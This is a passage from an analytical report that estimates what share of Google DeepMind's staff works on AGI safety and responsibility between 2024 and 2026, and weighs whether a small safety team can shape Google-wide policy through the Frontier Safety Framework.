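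An organization chart from The Information, a technology news site, provides a check. In March 2025 it put the staff under Hassabis at around 5,600, up from 2,500 two years earlier. Steady growth between those two figures would have produced this total by the middle of May 2024, 14 months into the 24:

2,500 × (5,600 ÷ 2,500)^(14/24) ≈ 4,000

If the laboratory had instead added the same number of people every month, it would have had about 4,300. The close match is partly luck, because Google moved whole teams into the laboratory at once, including the Gemini chatbot team. But 4,000 is a reasonable estimate for 2024.

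The Information updated the chart in September 2025 and again gave 5,600 employees, "up from 2,500 two years ago". This looks like the March figure repeated, because a laboratory that had more than doubled in two years probably didn't stop growing for six months.

The estimates for 2026 conflict. Revelio Labs' *How many employees work at DeepMind?* puts the total at 4,013 in March 2026, up from 1,917 in 2023. Compared with the figure of 5,600 for a year earlier, that would mean the laboratory had lost more than a quarter of its staff. But *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) cites data from the company Zeki showing that in the third quarter of 2026 the laboratory was still hiring about two researchers and advanced engineers for each one who left.

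Revelio Labs probably counts fewer of the lab's employees every year, since its 2023 figure is also about a quarter below the 2,500 that The Information reported. If it relies on online profiles, it could miss employees who joined the lab with another Google team and still list Google as their employer.

TrueUp, a job tracker, lists 7,000 employees. It gives no date or method, but the page mentions an executive who arrived in March 2026. According to Zeki, the laboratory's research and engineering staff has grown by 27% a year since 2022. At that rate, 5,600 would grow to about 7,100 in a year, so 7,000 is plausible. It could still be too high, because hiring has slowed relative to departures since the second quarter of 2023, when the laboratory hired about 12 people in research and engineering roles for each one who left.

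### The accounts of the British company

British companies usually state their average number of employees in the annual accounts they file with Companies House, the country's company register. But DeepMind's *Directors' Report and Financial Statements* for 2024 contain no such number, because other Alphabet companies directly employ the workforce.

They do include staff and related costs, which other Alphabet companies charge to the British one. These rose by 22%, from £826.2 million in 2023 to £1,011.9 million in 2024. FutureSearch's *What will DeepMind Technologies Limited's reported average UK headcount for FY2027 be*, a forecast, cites estimates of roughly 1,000 to 2,000 British staff. Dividing the 2024 costs by those numbers gives:

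£1,011.9 million ÷ 2,000 ≈ £506,000 per person

£1,011.9 million ÷ 1,000 ≈ £1.01 million per person

An outsider can't calculate the headcount from the bill without knowing the average cost of an employee. Some of the money went on "other related costs", and higher pay for the same researchers would raise the bill as much as new hires would.

A British total would be the wrong denominator for ASAT, because the team has members in California as well as London. Dividing all 30 to 50 of them by 1,000 to 2,000 British staff gives 1.5% to 5%, which is too high. The legal company also differs from the laboratory. Its directors wrote that the 2023 merger with Google Brain had no impact on the company's operations, although the merger changed the laboratory a great deal.

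### Google Research and Alphabet

Google appears never to have published a staff total for Google Research either, and there isn't a good way to infer one. An estimate from before April 2024 would include the model builders and Responsible AI teams that Google moved to Google DeepMind that month, so adding it to a later Google DeepMind total would count those people twice.

Alphabet reported 181,269 employees on September 30, 2024, and 190,167 a year later. By mid-2026 the number was nearly 199,000, according to FutureSearch. Alphabet breaks down its revenue by business but not its headcount, so its filings don't show how many employees work on AI. The company added 8,898 people in the year to September 2025, more than any estimate of Google DeepMind's entire staff.

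### The people who build Gemini

The July 2025 technical report on Gemini 2.5 lists more than 3,000 contributors, a rough measure of how many people helped build the models. That number is equal to more than half of the laboratory's 5,600 staff, though some of the contributors probably worked in other parts of Google.

Such a list overstates full-time work because an engineer who spent three weeks repairing a data pipeline gets one line, and so does a researcher who spent two years on training. Suppose that 1,000 of 3,000 contributors worked on Gemini full-time and the other 2,000 gave it a tenth of their time:

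1,000 + (2,000 × 1/10) = 1,200

The full-time equivalent would then be well under half the number of names. The list also leaves people out. Most of the people who design and maintain the chips and data centers that Google's models run on would have no reason to appear in a report on one family of models, because that hardware serves many of Google's products.

The list can also include safety researchers. Any ASAT member whom the report credits for helping to test Gemini 2.5 belongs to both groups, so the comparison isn't strictly between people who build models and people who make them safe.

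### Shares for 2024, 2025 and 2026

The table pairs safety counts with staff totals from about the same time. The 2026 comparison uses the projection of 30 to 92 people for ASAT because the 2024 range is too old.

| Date | Safety staff and boundary | Total staff and boundary | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2024 | 30 to 50 in ASAT | About 4,000 in Google DeepMind, inferred from TIME | 0.75% to 1.25% |
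| August and September 2024 | 30 to 50 in ASAT | 181,269 in Alphabet | 0.017% to 0.028% |
| 2025 | 30 full-time equivalents in technical safety, estimated by McAleese | About 5,600 in Google DeepMind, from The Information | 0.5% |
| 2025 | 42 authors of safety publications | About 5,600 in Google DeepMind | 0.75% |
| 2025 | 42 authors of safety publications | More than 3,000 contributors to Gemini 2.5 | Under 1.4% |
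| 2026 | About 90 in the Responsibility unit, before its planned move | 4,013 to 7,000 in Google DeepMind, from Revelio Labs and TrueUp | 1.3% to 2.2% |
| 2026 | 120 to 182 in ASAT and the Responsibility unit, with ASAT projected | 4,013 to 7,000 in Google DeepMind | 1.7% to 4.5% |
| Mid-2026 | 120 to 182 in ASAT and the Responsibility unit, with ASAT projected | Nearly 199,000 in Alphabet | 0.06% to 0.09% |

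ASAT made up about one in 100 of the laboratory's staff in 2024. This is the most reliable of the shares for the laboratory, because the team's leader gave the team's size and figures from two news organizations support the laboratory's headcount. Allowing for the rounding in TIME's report widens the range only slightly, to between 0.7% and 1.4%.

The rows for 2025 are rougher estimates. McAleese estimated working time while The Information counted people, and the 42 authors probably include some who weren't in ASAT. The fall from about 1% in 2024 to 0.5% or 0.75% in 2025 therefore isn't good evidence that the team was cut.

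For 2026, the high end of the wider share is less likely than the low end because it requires ASAT to have grown by 38% a year and the laboratory to have only 4,013 people, a total that looks too small. However, including Gemini Safety and Voices of All in Alignment would raise the share by an unknown amount.

### How the share can change without any hiring in safety

ASAT nearly doubled between the end of 2022 and August 2024. Working backward from Shah's range gives 16 to 26 people at the end of 2022, or 0.6% to 1.0% of the laboratory's 2,500 employees in early 2023. By mid-2024 the share was 0.75% to 1.25%. It rose by only about a fifth because the laboratory had also grown, by 60%.

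Much of that growth came from teams that already belonged to Google. Headcount rose from 2,500 to 5,600 in two years, or about 50% a year, far more than the 27% a year that Zeki found for researchers and engineers. The two rates cover different periods and different staff, but one would expect a gap that large if Google had moved in product teams with many employees who were not researchers or engineers.

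If ASAT had stopped growing in August 2024, its share would have fallen again by March 2025, to between 0.5% and 0.9% (30 to 50 of 5,600 people). To keep its share, the team would have needed to grow by 40%, to between 42 and 70 people, in a little over half a year. Shah thought that growing by more than about 25% in a short time could do harm, so a safety team growing at a sensible pace can easily become a smaller part of a laboratory that is absorbing other teams.

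Moving other staff out has the opposite effect. Suppose that a laboratory of 5,600 has 50 people in ASAT and 90 in the Responsibility unit, and that it transfers the unit to another division along with 600 personnel, finance and policy staff. ASAT's share rises:

50 ÷ 5,600 ≈ 0.9%, and 50 ÷ 4,910 ≈ 1.0%

The combined share of ASAT and the unit falls, because only ASAT is left:

140 ÷ 5,600 = 2.5%, and 50 ÷ 4,910 ≈ 1.0%

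Nobody in this example has changed jobs, yet a press officer could truthfully announce that the AGI safety team's share of staff had risen, and a critic could truthfully reply that the share in safety and responsibility had more than halved.

### Choosing a denominator

Google DeepMind's total headcount is the most practical denominator, because there is at least a rough figure for each year and, unlike Alphabet's total, it covers only the laboratory. It can be used to calculate what share of the laboratory's staff work on a particular safety team. But it includes recruiters, lawyers and the designers of the Gemini app, who do no research. If Google moved 500 more app designers into the laboratory, the safety share would fall, though the models would be no more dangerous.

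Counting only researchers and engineers would be fairer to ASAT, which consists mostly of such people. Zeki's analysis is suitable for this because it covers research scientists, several kinds of engineers and members of technical staff, and excludes managers, executives, interns, customer-facing staff and people in nontechnical jobs. Zeki tracked 20,900 people in these roles at ten companies, but Nolan's article doesn't give a separate total for Google DeepMind. If they made up 60% of the laboratory in 2024, there would have been 2,400 of them, and ASAT's 30 to 50 people would have been 1.3% to 2.1%. An exact comparison would need the real number and would also have to exclude ASAT's managers.

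The number of model builders matters most to people who worry that work on AI capabilities is outpacing work on safety. An engineer who speeds up Gemini's training adds to that imbalance directly, while a recruiter does so only indirectly. It is hard to decide which jobs count as model building. Leaving out Google's chip designers would understate the effort behind Gemini. It would also make Google's ratio of safety staff to model builders look better than that of a laboratory that counts its infrastructure engineers as model builders.

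Alphabet's total headcount is exact and isn't affected by transfers within the company, but it is almost useless for measuring the AI workforce. It includes people who sell advertisements and maintain YouTube, so ASAT's share of Alphabet would rise if Google dismissed some of its advertising staff. The total would be more useful if Google published a count of everyone who contributes to frontier safety. That work is spread across many of Google's teams, so the right comparison for that count would be the whole company, or at least all its technical staff.

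None of these shares has an obvious right level. A safety team could make up 1% of a laboratory because the company neglects safety, or because the laboratory has added thousands of people to run a chatbot.

### Whether a small team can set policy for all of Google

Shah's answer to worries about the team's size is that its rules have much wider influence than its headcount suggests. When he invited applications in February 2025, he argued that the Frontier Safety Framework applies ASAT's approach at Google's scale, and that a step by Google usually influences policy more than the same step by a smaller company. The argument has some merit, because a rule that Google must test a model for dangerous capabilities before launch takes about as much effort to write for a company of 180,000 people as for one of 4,000.

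The framework's adoption is also evidence of influence. Shah said that Google, not just Google DeepMind, had published and updated it, and that this took a lot of consultation within the company rather than a quick approval from Hassabis and Legg. He also said that the first version came before the Seoul commitments of May 2024, in which AI companies promised to publish policies of this kind. The timing is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the framework appeared only days earlier and Google probably knew the commitments were coming.

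Even with a policy in place, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without details of its safety testing. That August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of violating international pledges on safe AI development. The accusation was about publishing the results, so it doesn't show that Google skipped the tests. But outsiders can hardly tell whether a company is following its own policy if it doesn't publish the results when it releases the model.

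A small group can win a company-wide commitment and later lose it, as happened with Google's policy on military work. When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, TIME reported, DeepMind's leaders obtained a promise that their technology would never be used for military or surveillance purposes. They also hoped that an independent ethics board would govern how Google used the technology, but the board met only once, and Google soon replaced it with its company-wide AI Principles. In February 2025, according to Nolan, Google removed from those principles a pledge not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms.

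Nearly 200 employees signed the May 2024 letter, four to seven times the number of people in ASAT. They wanted the laboratory's leaders to investigate whether militaries were using its technology through Google Cloud, end any such access, and set up a body to prevent it in future. At a staff meeting in June 2024, Ibrahim answered that the laboratory would not design or deploy AI for weapons or mass surveillance, and that Google's terms of service bound its cloud customers. Three months after the letter, four people with knowledge of the matter told TIME that Google had still done none of what the signatories wanted.

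Being on the safety team didn't give Turner much influence over the Pentagon contract either. He tried to enlist Jeff Dean, then Google's chief scientist, in his campaign, but Nolan reported that Turner's months of internal advocacy failed. More than 580 Google employees also signed an open letter urging Pichai to reconsider the deal.

These disputes only partly test Shah's argument. Assessing a model's dangerous capabilities is central to ASAT's job, while military contracts are outside it, and executives may well listen to the team on the first subject and ignore an employee's views on the second. The disputes do show that Google's leaders can keep a policy, change it or overrule its supporters, however many there are.

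A better test would be whether Google has delayed or changed a launch because of the Frontier Safety Framework, against its commercial interest. No such case is public. Gemini 3.5 Pro had missed three release dates by August 2026, but the three engineers who discussed the delays with Nolan blamed Google's failure to prioritize coding abilities, and none mentioned safety. The lack of a public case isn't strong evidence against the framework, because a company could fix a problem before setting a launch date and never mention it.

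Even if ASAT has all the influence Shah describes, that influence better explains how a small team can write rules than how it can carry them out. Google can use the same policy for many models, but someone has to test each new model, examine the results and check that the protections still work. That work grows as Google releases more models and gives them more abilities. Automation and partner teams can take on some of it. But in the post describing the team's reach, Shah also said that people were by far the team's biggest bottleneck, so he evidently didn't think influence over policy made up for a shortage of staff.
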